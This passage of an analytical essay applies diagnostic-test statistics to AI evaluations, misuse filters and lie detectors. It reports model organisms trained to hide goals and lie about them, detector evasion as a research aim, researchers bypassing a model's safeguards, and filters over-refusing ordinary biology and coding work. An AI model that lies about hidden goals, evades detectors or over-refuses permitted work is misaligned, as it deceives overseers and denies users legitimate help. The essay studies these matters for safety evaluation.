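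Accuracy can also change with prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease, because a clinic where the disease is common usually sees a different mix of people both with and without it. This can happen even though sensitivity is calculated only from people with the disease and specificity only from those without it. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Leeflang and colleagues in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses showed a significant link between prevalence and accuracy. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If the disease is 20 points more common in a specialist clinic than in a family practice, specificity there might be 2 to 10 points lower.

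### Extreme cases in AI evaluation

A developer could easily make the same mistake with Test E. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gives novices real help exactly when its average score over endless repeats would be 60 or more. Test E has a standard error of 5 points in its basic form, with 50 questions, one grader and one run.

| True averages of the models studied | Sensitivity | Specificity |
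|---|---|---|
| Half at 85, half at 30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Half at 63, half at 57 | 73% | 73% |

A developer who checked Test E only on old, weak models and the strongest new ones would conclude that it never fails. But nobody needs the test to decide about those models. They need it for models near 60, where it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Even the most careful design considered earlier, with a standard error of 2.6, would be wrong for about one in eight of them. Real results would probably be worse, because a model's score is only a rough guide to how much it helps novices.

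The filters that the developer adds after a high score have the same weakness. Suppose the developer tests a filter on blatant requests for help with a weapon and on questions about cooking, and it blocks 98% of the weapon requests and 1% of the cooking questions. In use, most people with bad intentions disguise their requests, and most innocent biology questions come from students. If four-fifths of harmful requests are disguised and the filter catches only 60% of those, its sensitivity will be 68%. If it also blocks 20% of the students' questions, its specificity will be close to 80%. The students' questions cause false positives because they resemble harmful ones, as inflamed bowels resembled cancer on the CEA test.

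### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers who build detectors for lying or hidden goals rarely have natural cases to test them on, so many use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The name comes from biology, where scientists study a disease in mice because they can produce it on demand.

*Did you lie?* (2026) describes a careful version of this approach. It tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie about facts they knew, and on 13 model organisms built from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model. One type had a hidden concern for animal welfare, and dodged or reframed requests for things like meat recipes or trophy-hunting tips. Every organism reasoned openly about its hidden behaviour in its written working, then denied the behaviour when asked directly.

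That pattern gives researchers unusually clear examples of lying, but it also makes the organisms resemble the patients with established cancer in the first CEA study. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident might show it only occasionally, or never write it down. The researchers left out one variant because it did not lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. Their reason was sound, but an inconsistent liar may be closer to a natural case than the 13 that remained.

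Radiologists face a similar choice when a scan is unreadable. Pavlou and colleagues advise against dropping these patients, because that leaves only the clearly positive and clearly negative results. They prefer to add an "indeterminate" row to the two-by-two table and count each indeterminate result as an error when calculating accuracy. In a pooled analysis of heart scans, this stricter method gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for more lenient methods. An evaluator could likewise keep the inconsistent liar in a separate row and report how the detectors did on it.

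The honest examples in a test set need variety too. If they are all plain statements of fact, the detector may never be tested on honest mistakes, hedged opinions or lines spoken in a story, which are the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

In *Did you lie?*, the researchers induced both groups of lies, so the results cannot show how much accuracy would fall on lies that arose naturally. The researchers set aside several complications, including a wider range of motives, and regard training model organisms to evade the detectors as an important next step. They present the tests as a way to improve detectors and find their weaknesses, so a company that used such results to declare a new model honest would be going beyond that purpose.

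### In defence of extreme cases

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer to call the phenomenon a "spectrum effect", because a test really does perform differently in different groups. A figure for one group, such as severe cases, is correct for that group, and the mistake is to quote it as though it applied to everyone. The variation can also be useful. In an exercise test for heart disease that they cite, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure, but by only 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. A doctor who knows both numbers can interpret a result better than one who knows only the average. Similarly, a developer could publish a filter's results separately for blatant and disguised requests.

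A more practical defence of using extreme cases is that they may be the only ones available at first. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a deliberate lie, researchers who sampled conversations as they came would need about 500,000 to collect 50 lies. They would also have to recognise the lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples that anyone can confidently label. Developers of medical AI face the same constraint. According to Pavlou and colleagues, developers of image-reading software still typically start with case-control studies, which are convenient and make it easier to establish a reference standard.

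It makes sense to start with extreme cases because a detector that cannot catch a blatant liar is not worth testing further. Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A pass justifies a harder study, and a developer should not rely on the detector until someone has done one.

### A better way to choose the cases

For Test E, the developers who use it could begin by listing every model that any of them considered releasing over, say, two years. This is the equivalent of enrolling consecutive patients. They could not afford an uplift study on each model, so they would choose some at random from each range of scores, with more from the range near the cut-off. Suppose there are 40 models and money for 12 studies:

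| Test E score | Models considered | Uplift studies | Models each study stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 45 to 75 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Above 75 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If Test E is right about all four of the outer models and six of the eight in the middle, its estimated accuracy across all 40 models is (20 + 12 + 4) / 40, or 90%. Near the cut-off it is 75%. The developers should publish both figures, but only the second helps readers judge how far to trust a score of 62. They should also fix the cut-off of 60 before seeing the results, because choosing one afterwards to fit the data tends to overstate a test's accuracy, especially in a small study.

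This plan removes the bias but leaves much uncertainty. With six right out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy near the cut-off runs from about 35% to 97%. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about 72 uplift studies of borderline models, far more than anyone is likely to pay for. Developers could add to the sample cheaply by including copies of a model saved partway through training, but these are so alike that each adds less information than a separate model would.

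Detectors and filters are easier, because one model produces millions of conversations. A developer could take all the traffic from one week, sort it by the detector's score and have people review a random sample from each range, again with extra cases from near the cut-off. If natural cases are too rare even for that, researchers could train model organisms that misbehave to different degrees, some in nearly every conversation and others only occasionally, and see at what point the detector begins to fail.

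Medical researchers have known about these remedies for decades but apply them unevenly. Of the 487 studies that Rutjes and colleagues examined, 130 clearly used a consecutive sample, and 167 did not describe how the researchers chose their patients. Under current reporting guidelines, researchers should state how severe the disease was among their participants. AI developers could adopt that rule immediately by publishing how many of their test cases were blatant, how many were borderline, and how well the evaluation performed on each.

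## What does a positive or negative result mean when the danger is rare?

Even when researchers have measured sensitivity and specificity on the right mix of cases, they also need to know how common the disease is to judge how far to trust a single result. In the PSA table at the start, 32 of the 48 men with high readings had cancer, so the positive predictive value, the share of high readings that were right, was 67%. It was fairly high because one man in five had cancer. If only one in 50 did, a high reading on the same test with the same cut-off would be right 14% of the time.

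### From Bayes' rule to counts

A positive result can come about in two ways. Either the case has the target condition and the test detects it, which has a probability of prevalence × sensitivity, or the case does not have it and the test raises a false alarm, which has a probability of (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

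Suppose a filter for dangerous biology requests has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and checks 10,000 conversations:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 97% |

Most doctors cannot do this calculation, according to studies cited in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*. The paper recommends using counts like those in the table. In its example, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women, nine with cancer and about 89 without it test positive, so only about 9% of those who test positive have cancer.

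When a condition is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity for confirming that it is present. At 1% prevalence, raising the filter's sensitivity from 90% to 100% would lift the predictive value of a positive result only from 15% to 17%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99.9% would lift it to 90%.

Negative results are nearly always right at 1% prevalence, mostly because 99% of the conversations are harmless. When the filter doesn't flag a conversation, the chance that it is harmful falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Only better sensitivity could reduce that chance much further, so a test for ruling something out needs to be very sensitive.

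Researchers cannot calculate predictive values from a case-control study, because they chose the prevalence themselves. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives the example of a study that compared 63 patients who had a spinal abscess with 126 who had only back pain. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had a particular trio of symptoms, and the study reported a predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That would be correct only if a third of emergency patients with back pain had an abscess. If 1% did, the predictive value would be 9%. Developers would make the same mistake if they tested a lie detector on equal numbers of lies and honest answers and quoted its predictive value from that test.

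### Likelihood ratios and second tests

Likelihood ratios separate what the test contributes from what was already known. The Michigan researchers estimated them from doctors' changes of mind, but one can also calculate them from a test's accuracy:

- Likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18
- Likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105

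The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At 1% prevalence, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 15%, as in the table.

If a second test of the same accuracy makes independent errors, its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds again. The first filter flagged 90 harmful and 495 harmless conversations. An independent second filter would flag 81 of those harmful conversations and about 25 of the harmless ones, raising the predictive value from 15% to 77%. Requiring both filters to flag a conversation would also reduce sensitivity from 90% to 81%. If both filters react to the same technical vocabulary, however, and the second flags half of the 495 harmless conversations, the predictive value would be only 25%. A second filter that repeated every error of the first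 would add no information.

Kohn and colleagues note that two tests for one disease usually share errors, since both tend to miss mild cases. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured something similar in classifiers, the automated filters that check conversations for help with weapons. They combined a separate classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity. This pair stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did, and the probe's and classifier's scores were less closely correlated than the two classifiers' scores.

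In their final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic based on the combined score, or about one in 110 of the conversations sent to the classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a positive result there only triggers another test.

For Test E, a second run with the same questions and graders would share most of the first run's errors, so an uplift study would be a much better second test.

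### Counting false alarms in conversations

A developer with millions of conversations can calculate a filter's predictive values from a reviewed sample, much as a hospital would with its patients, and check them again the next month. All the reasoning so far applies, although people with bad intentions may change their wording once they learn what the filter blocks.

The answer depends heavily on what one counts, as published refusal rates illustrate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's approach with a system that refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% in a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall from 0.38% probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where they set the cut-off.

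Both figures are refusal rates, which include correct refusals. To get a predictive value, one also needs the prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / share of traffic refused

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations. It refuses 50 conversations in every 100,000, of which about one is harmful, so about 2% of refusals are correct. If one conversation in 5,000 is harmful and the classifier's refusal and catch rates are the same, 36% of refusals are correct. A low refusal rate is compatible with both cases, so someone has to review the refused conversations to find out which is closer.

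An average false alarm rate also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A chemist would therefore get far more false alarms than most users. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors without letting more attacks through, so the errors were partly due to the classifiers' limited ability.

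Anthropic set its filters more cautiously for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier objects, a less capable model answers instead. At launch Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Testers saw higher rates on technical work. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of its tasks, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. (A session can contain many exchanges, so none of these percentages is directly comparable with the 0.05%.)

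One of the affected users was Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes how he asked Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of the program in another programming language, and the classifier rejected the request at once. Earlier Claude models had helped him convert several of his laboratory's other programs. His case shows how a request can look dangerous because of its subject, though a single case doesn't establish how often this happens.

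### What is the prevalence among frontier models?

Test E checks AI models, but only a few dozen frontier models exist, and they are not a random sample of any larger population. Doctors face a version of this difficulty. Kohn and colleagues prefer the term "pretest probability", which they define as the prevalence among patients like the one being examined, so someone has to decide which patients are similar enough to count. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

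Suppose developers have released 40 models in two years, and uplift studies somehow showed that four of them really help novices. All four are among the newest five. If Test E has the same accuracy as the filter, the meaning of a new model's score depends on the comparison group:

| Reference class | Share that help novices | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
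| All 40 models | 10% | 67% | 1% |
| The 10 most capable | 40% | 92% | 7% |
| The newest five | 80% | 99% | 30% |

All three rows use the same evidence and arithmetic. The choice of comparison group matters most when interpreting a low score. A low score nearly rules out the danger if one compares the new model with all 40, but leaves a serious risk if one compares it with the newest five.

The newest models are usually the better guide to the base rate, because capabilities keep rising. OpenAI chose to treat GPT-5's main reasoning model as "High" for biological and chemical risk at release, without definitive evidence that it crossed that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same label, in both biology and cybersecurity, to all three models in the family, including the smallest. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that a later model, Astra, met its critical threshold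 for cybersecurity. Some of these labels are precautions rather than findings, but a base rate taken from the models of 2024 would now be far too low.

Bayes' rule still works as a check on judgement. A decision-maker who gave a model a 10% chance of helping novices, and who believes Test E's stated accuracy, should raise that to 67% after a high score. Someone who raises it only to 20% has to explain why. But the 67% is not a measured success rate, because the 10% is an opinion about similarity and the accuracy figures come from older models, which may differ from the new one in ways that affect the test. Models from one company also share data and methods, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated patients.

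### How probable must the danger be before acting?

A probability of 7% might justify extra safeguards or might not, depending on the costs of the two errors. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which for Test E means adding safeguards to a harmless model. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the probability of danger is p:

- Expected cost of adding the safeguards = (1 − p) × F
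- Expected cost of leaving them out = p × M

The two are equal when p = F / (F + M). Above that action threshold, adding the safeguards is the cheaper choice.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this rule for medical treatment, where M is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and F is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The rule matches how doctors behave in clear cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very likely, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

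If a miss on Test E costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A model that scores low would then go out with ordinary safeguards if its developer started from 10%, because the probability falls to 1%. A developer who started from 40% would still be at 7% after a low score and should add the safeguards anyway. For each ratio of costs, there is a limited range of starting probabilities in which Test E's result can change the decision:

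| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Action threshold | Starting probabilities for which the result matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1% to 66% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.1% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006% to 0.9% |

If a developer considers a miss 1,000 times worse than a false alarm and thinks there is even a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, it should add the safeguards without waiting for the score. OpenAI's decision on GPT-5 is consistent with such a threshold, although the company gave no number.

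Treating every score above 60 alike also wastes information. Kohn and colleagues recommend dividing a continuous result into three or more intervals, each with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose that 10% of dangerous models and 8% of harmless ones score between 55 and 65, while 85% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones score above 65. A score of 62 then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 12%. A score of 80 has a ratio of 42.5 and raises it from 10% to 83%.

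The ratio F/M can also go into a single measure of a test's value. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), compared 32 measures and recommends reporting one of this type, called net benefit:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × F/M) / number of cases

At 1% prevalence, the filter correctly flagged 90 of the 10,000 conversations and wrongly flagged 495. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the 495 false alarms are as bad as 4.95 misses, so the filter's net benefit is 90 − 4.95, or about 85 misses avoided. If a miss is only five times as bad, the net benefit is 90 − 99 = −9, and the developer would do better with no filter. F1, the score that rewarded always answering "unsafe" on the R-Judge benchmark, was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of the review's criteria.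 One of those criteria was whether a measure properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

The threshold formula gives the wrong answer if it counts the same harm twice. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn that this happens when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, such as a second blood clot. For that situation they derive a different threshold for the risk of the outcome itself, which is the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. Suppose the safeguards do 1% as much harm as a serious misuse and would prevent half of such misuses. They are worthwhile if the chance of misuse without them is above 2%. Test E's target condition is the ability to help novices, so the original formula applies, but M must then allow for the chance that nobody misuses a model that has this ability.

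### What can a run of clean results prove?

Developers often report that testers found no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For small p, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

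Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting operations with no complications. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. If a filter blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test, it may still let through as many as 1% of such requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need three million trials in which nothing gets through.

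The rule assumes that testers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers checked for adverse effects, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. If an automated grader recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The trials must also resemble real use, but past attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could defeat an earlier two-stage version of their classifiers. In 569,000 queries, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Applied naively, the rule would put the success rate below one in 190,000. Yet experts working outside the rewards programme did find such methods, using automated tools and considerable effort. An attacker who finds one can reuse and share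 it, so a low success rate per attempt should not reassure anyone.

For whole models, the rule provides almost no reassurance. If a company has released 30 models without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of one is 10% per release, and that applies to the next model only if it is no more dangerous than the others.

False alarms can be missing from the record too. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a baby, Casey, whose father was one of the authors. She tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The new test had screened 13,000 babies before her without a single positive result. Assuming perfect sensitivity, the predictive value depended almost entirely on an unknown false-positive rate:

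| Assumed false-positive rate | Probability that Casey has the disorder |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 13,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 in 13,000 (rule of three) | 1.7% |

To narrow the range, they started from an estimate based on knowledge of the test: one false positive in 1,000. They treated this as if it were one false positive already seen in 1,000 tests, added the 13,000 clean results, and got a rate of one in 14,000. That gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder. Other reasonable starting estimates would have given roughly 1% to 11%. Follow-up tests found that she was healthy.

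When experts disagree about the starting estimate, Smith, Winkler and Fryback suggest reporting all the estimates and the resulting probabilities, because they may all lead to the same action. This suits frontier models well. With a 2% action threshold, safeguards are warranted after a high score on Test E under all three reference classes. After a low score, only the comparison with all 40 models supports omitting them, so that is when the choice of reference class needs defending.

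### Are false alarms a fair price for preventing a catastrophe?

Anthropic has openly argued for accepting false positives. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but judged that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It adds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A broad filter gave most users more access than no release would have.

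The threshold formula supports this reasoning when M is very large compared with F. But an infinite M makes the threshold zero, which means the developer should block every request and release nothing. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to give M a finite size and count F honestly, including the work that blocking stops researchers from doing. Anthropic regards biology and medicine as the field where AI could do the most good.

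Some false alarms are very disruptive. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted twin Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no quick way to verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 returned only on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, users lost the models for more than two weeks over a false alarm. The new classifier that Anthropic trained in response also flags more harmless coding requests.

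Frequent false alarms can weaken the protection a filter provides. If 2% of flagged conversations are harmful, a reviewer will on average clear about 50 harmless ones for each harmful one. If the reviewer then becomes careless and dismisses half of the real warnings, a filter with 90% sensitivity works like one with 45%.

Much of this conflict disappears if the developer sets a separate probability threshold for each response. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm. Sending a harmless request to a weaker model does 1 unit, so the threshold for that response is about 0.1%, and a flag that is right 2% of the time justifies it. Suspending a harmless user's account does perhaps 100 units, which puts the threshold at 9%. The same flag is not enough to justify a suspension, but a positive result from a second, independent check with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability to 25%,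 which is enough. Casey's doctors similarly ordered more tests before treating her.

A low threshold does not justify false alarms that better engineering could remove. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests. The net benefit depends on what "generally" means. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, one additional miss cancels the benefit of answering 1,000 harmless requests.

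## When does an accurate test do no good?

A more accurate test gives fewer false alarms and misses, but a correct result is useful only if someone can act on it and the action helps. Some of the clearest failures come from cancer screening, in which doctors test people who have no symptoms. Several screening tests found real tumours earlier but did not save lives.

### Why finding a disease early may not help

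Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms when he is 67 and kill him at 70. A screening test finds it five years earlier, when he is 62, but treatment does nothing and he still dies at 70. He now lives for eight years after his diagnosis instead of three. If every patient were like him, screening would raise five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anyone living longer. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

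Screening also finds slow-growing tumours more easily than fast-growing ones, an effect called length bias. Annual screening has about four chances to find a tumour that is detectable for four years before it causes symptoms. If the tumour is detectable for only three months, the chance that a test falls within that period is about one in four. Patients whose tumours are found by screening therefore tend to live longer than other patients, even if treatment helps neither group.

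Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. Suppose 100 people get cancer and 40 of them survive for five years. Screening then finds harmless tumours in another 100 people, who all survive. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 70%, but the same 60 people die, and 100 others may have had unnecessary surgery. Accuracy figures don't show this problem, because a pathologist would confirm the harmless tumours as cancer and researchers would count them as true positives.

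Early detection is also useless if treatment works no better early than late. The follow-up to a positive result can injure people, whether the result is true or false, because it may involve repeated scans, a biopsy or an operation.

Survival after diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of whether screening works. Researchers have to count deaths among everyone they offered the test, including people whose cancer it missed, and compare those deaths with deaths in a similar group without the test.

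### Screening babies for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of early childhood, looked ideal for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 90% of children who fall ill with it have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine. Doctors also cure about 90% of patients diagnosed before 18 months of age. Kyoto began screening babies in 1973, and a national programme followed in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) cites a 1984 study that found survival had risen from 17.1% to 72.2% after Kyoto introduced the test.

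Researchers in Canada and Germany checked whether fewer children died where the test was offered. Neither group randomised individual children. The Canadian team offered the test to about 500,000 babies born in Quebec over five years and compared them with 2.4 million babies born in areas without screening. The German team offered it in six states and compared them with the other ten.

| | Quebec | Germany |
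|---|---|---|
| Age at testing | 3 weeks and 6 months | 1 year |
| Share of children tested | 91% and 74% | 61% |
| Cases found | 118, against 54.5 expected | About double the usual rate |
| Deaths per 100,000 with screening | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000 without screening | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

Screening doubled the number of diagnoses, but the number of deaths stayed about the same and advanced cases did not become rarer. Molecular tests later showed that most of the tumours found by screening would have disappeared on their own or responded to surgery and mild chemotherapy. Screening tended to miss the dangerous tumours, because they did not release the chemicals the test detected or grew too fast to be caught. Other dangerous tumours resisted treatment even when they were small.

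The Japanese evidence was less consistent. One study found that mortality from neuroblastoma was 72% lower among screened children than among unscreened ones. But only 10% of families had stayed out, and their children may have been more likely to die of other causes too. The researchers wanted to check this, but the health ministry did not let them use death certificates. Japan halted the programme in 2004. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka et al., 2016) found no increase in deaths in Osaka's cancer registry after screening stopped. Treatment had improved and the disease is rare, so the study could have missed a small effect.

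Some doctors in North America had wanted to start screening newborns without waiting for a trial. Woods cites an estimate that waiting spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment and spared another 5,000 a false alarm.

### Screening for ovarian cancer

Doctors have a better reason to look for ovarian cancer early, because more than 90% of women survive if it is found at stage I, while five-year survival is 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) reports a British trial that randomly assigned 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 to an annual blood test, an annual ultrasound scan or no screening. The blood test measured a protein called CA125. Software compared each woman's level with her earlier readings, and women with a worrying rise also had a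 scan. Screening continued until 2011, and the researchers followed the women until 2020, for a median of 16 years.

The blood test found cancers earlier. Women who had it were diagnosed with 47% more stage I cancers and 24.5% fewer stage IV cancers than women who had no screening. Yet 0.58% of the women tested died of the disease, compared with 0.61% of the unscreened women, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.58). Ultrasound did not significantly change either the stage at diagnosis or the number of deaths.

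Overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation, because about 1% of women in every group were diagnosed with the disease. Menon and colleagues think the cancers found early were aggressive ones that early treatment could not cure. Among women with stage I cancer, 15% in the blood-test group died of it, compared with 9% in the unscreened group. The test also made little difference to the number of cancers found at stage III, the stage at which most are found, so stage III and IV cases together fell by only about 10%. Treatment has improved since 2011, so the same test might do more good now. But Menon and colleagues recommend against screening the general population, and want future trials to use deaths as the main outcome.

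### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri, made by the company Grail, is a blood test for many cancers at once. It looks for fragments of DNA with chemical patterns typical of tumours and predicts which organ they came from. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (2026), by Neal, Dolly and colleagues, reports its accuracy over three annual rounds in England. Of 197,146 tests, 1,801 were positive, and 937 of those (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis. Specificity was 99.55%. Sensitivity was 30.7%, so the test missed more than two-thirds of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

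*Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports patient outcomes from a Grail-funded trial that randomised 142,250 people aged 50 to 77. Everyone gave blood, but the laboratory tested only half of the participants' samples and stored the rest. The planners had expected testing to reduce diagnoses at stage III or IV by about 20% across 12 types of cancer that cause most cancer deaths.

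| Diagnoses of the 12 cancers | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 |

The combined rate of stage III and IV cancers was 3% higher in the tested group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 14% higher, so the trial missed its main goal. The rate of stage IV cancers was 14% lower, with an interval from 26% lower to no difference. Screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. This fourfold difference shows only that the test finds cancer, as the tests in the neuroblastoma programmes also did.

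On the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, the investigators emphasise that the reduction in stage IV diagnoses grew from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. The first round of any screening programme picks up a backlog of existing cancers, so later rounds are a better guide to regular testing. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that some of the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have been found at stage IV. They consider overdiagnosis unlikely, but acknowledge that the current data cannot distinguish it from earlier detection.

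Outside experts were more cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results* (May 2026). Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research called the explanation for the stage III cancers speculative and said Grail had presented its findings too favourably. He also worried that follow-up scans and biopsies would take resources from patients with symptoms. Nitzan Rosenfeld of the Barts Cancer Institute was more impressed by the accuracy, since only 6% of people whom English doctors refer urgently for suspected cancer turn out to have it. Houlston's worry about resources and Rosenfeld's point about accuracy are both reasonable. At the trial's false alarm rate, testing 10 million people a year would produce about 44,000 false alarms.

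Rosenfeld added that the trial would have left doubts even if it had met its goal, because it did not measure deaths. In the ovarian trial, a larger fall in stage IV cancers did not detectably reduce deaths, which supports his point. But Menon and colleagues note that much of the benefit of screening for bowel and lung cancer comes from reducing stage IV disease. The Galleri researchers will analyse deaths three and six years after the final visits, but they did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths, so even those results may be inconclusive. According to Rosenfeld, a trial that measured deaths properly would take nearly two decades, by which time the test would probably be obsolete.

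Regulators may decide whether to approve a test before anyone knows if it helps patients. Mogensen's *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle* reports that on 23 September 2026 a panel advising the FDA voted unanimously that Grail's Galleri test was safe, but only 6–4 that it was effective and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. According to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026), the panel wanted Grail to drop the claim of "early" detection, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in deciding on approval.

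### From a score to less harm

AI evaluations also prevent harm only indirectly. Test E does good only if its score changes the developer's decision, the developer then adds a safeguard, and the safeguard stops misuse that would otherwise have happened.

| Step | How it could fail for Test E |
|---|---|
| Score to decision | The developer would choose the same safeguards whatever the score |
| Score to decision | The score arrives after the release |
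| Decision to safeguard | Nobody has a safeguard that works against the danger |
| Safeguard to less harm | Novices get round the filters, or use another company's model |

A developer could repeat the neuroblastoma mistake by judging its evaluations by how many dangerous models or behaviours they detect. More testing would raise that count even if every release went ahead as planned.

Company safety frameworks only loosely specify how a score should lead to a decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. This vagueness makes it hard to predict how a company will respond to a given result. Flexibility has some value while the science is immature, but it also means that a company may take no substantial action after an alarming score.

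Late results are a particular problem for uplift studies, because newer models can come out before a study ends, as happened during the laboratory trial of novices. The company can still add filters after a late result, unless people have downloaded the model, but this won't undo any earlier misuse.

Even when a result arrives in time, there may be no remedy for the problem it reveals. Stelling and colleagues report that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, the companies' frameworks mostly describe open research questions. A company can always withhold the model, but if that is the only remedy and the company won't consider it, an accurate warning is about as useful as early diagnosis of an untreatable cancer.

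### Three results from 2025

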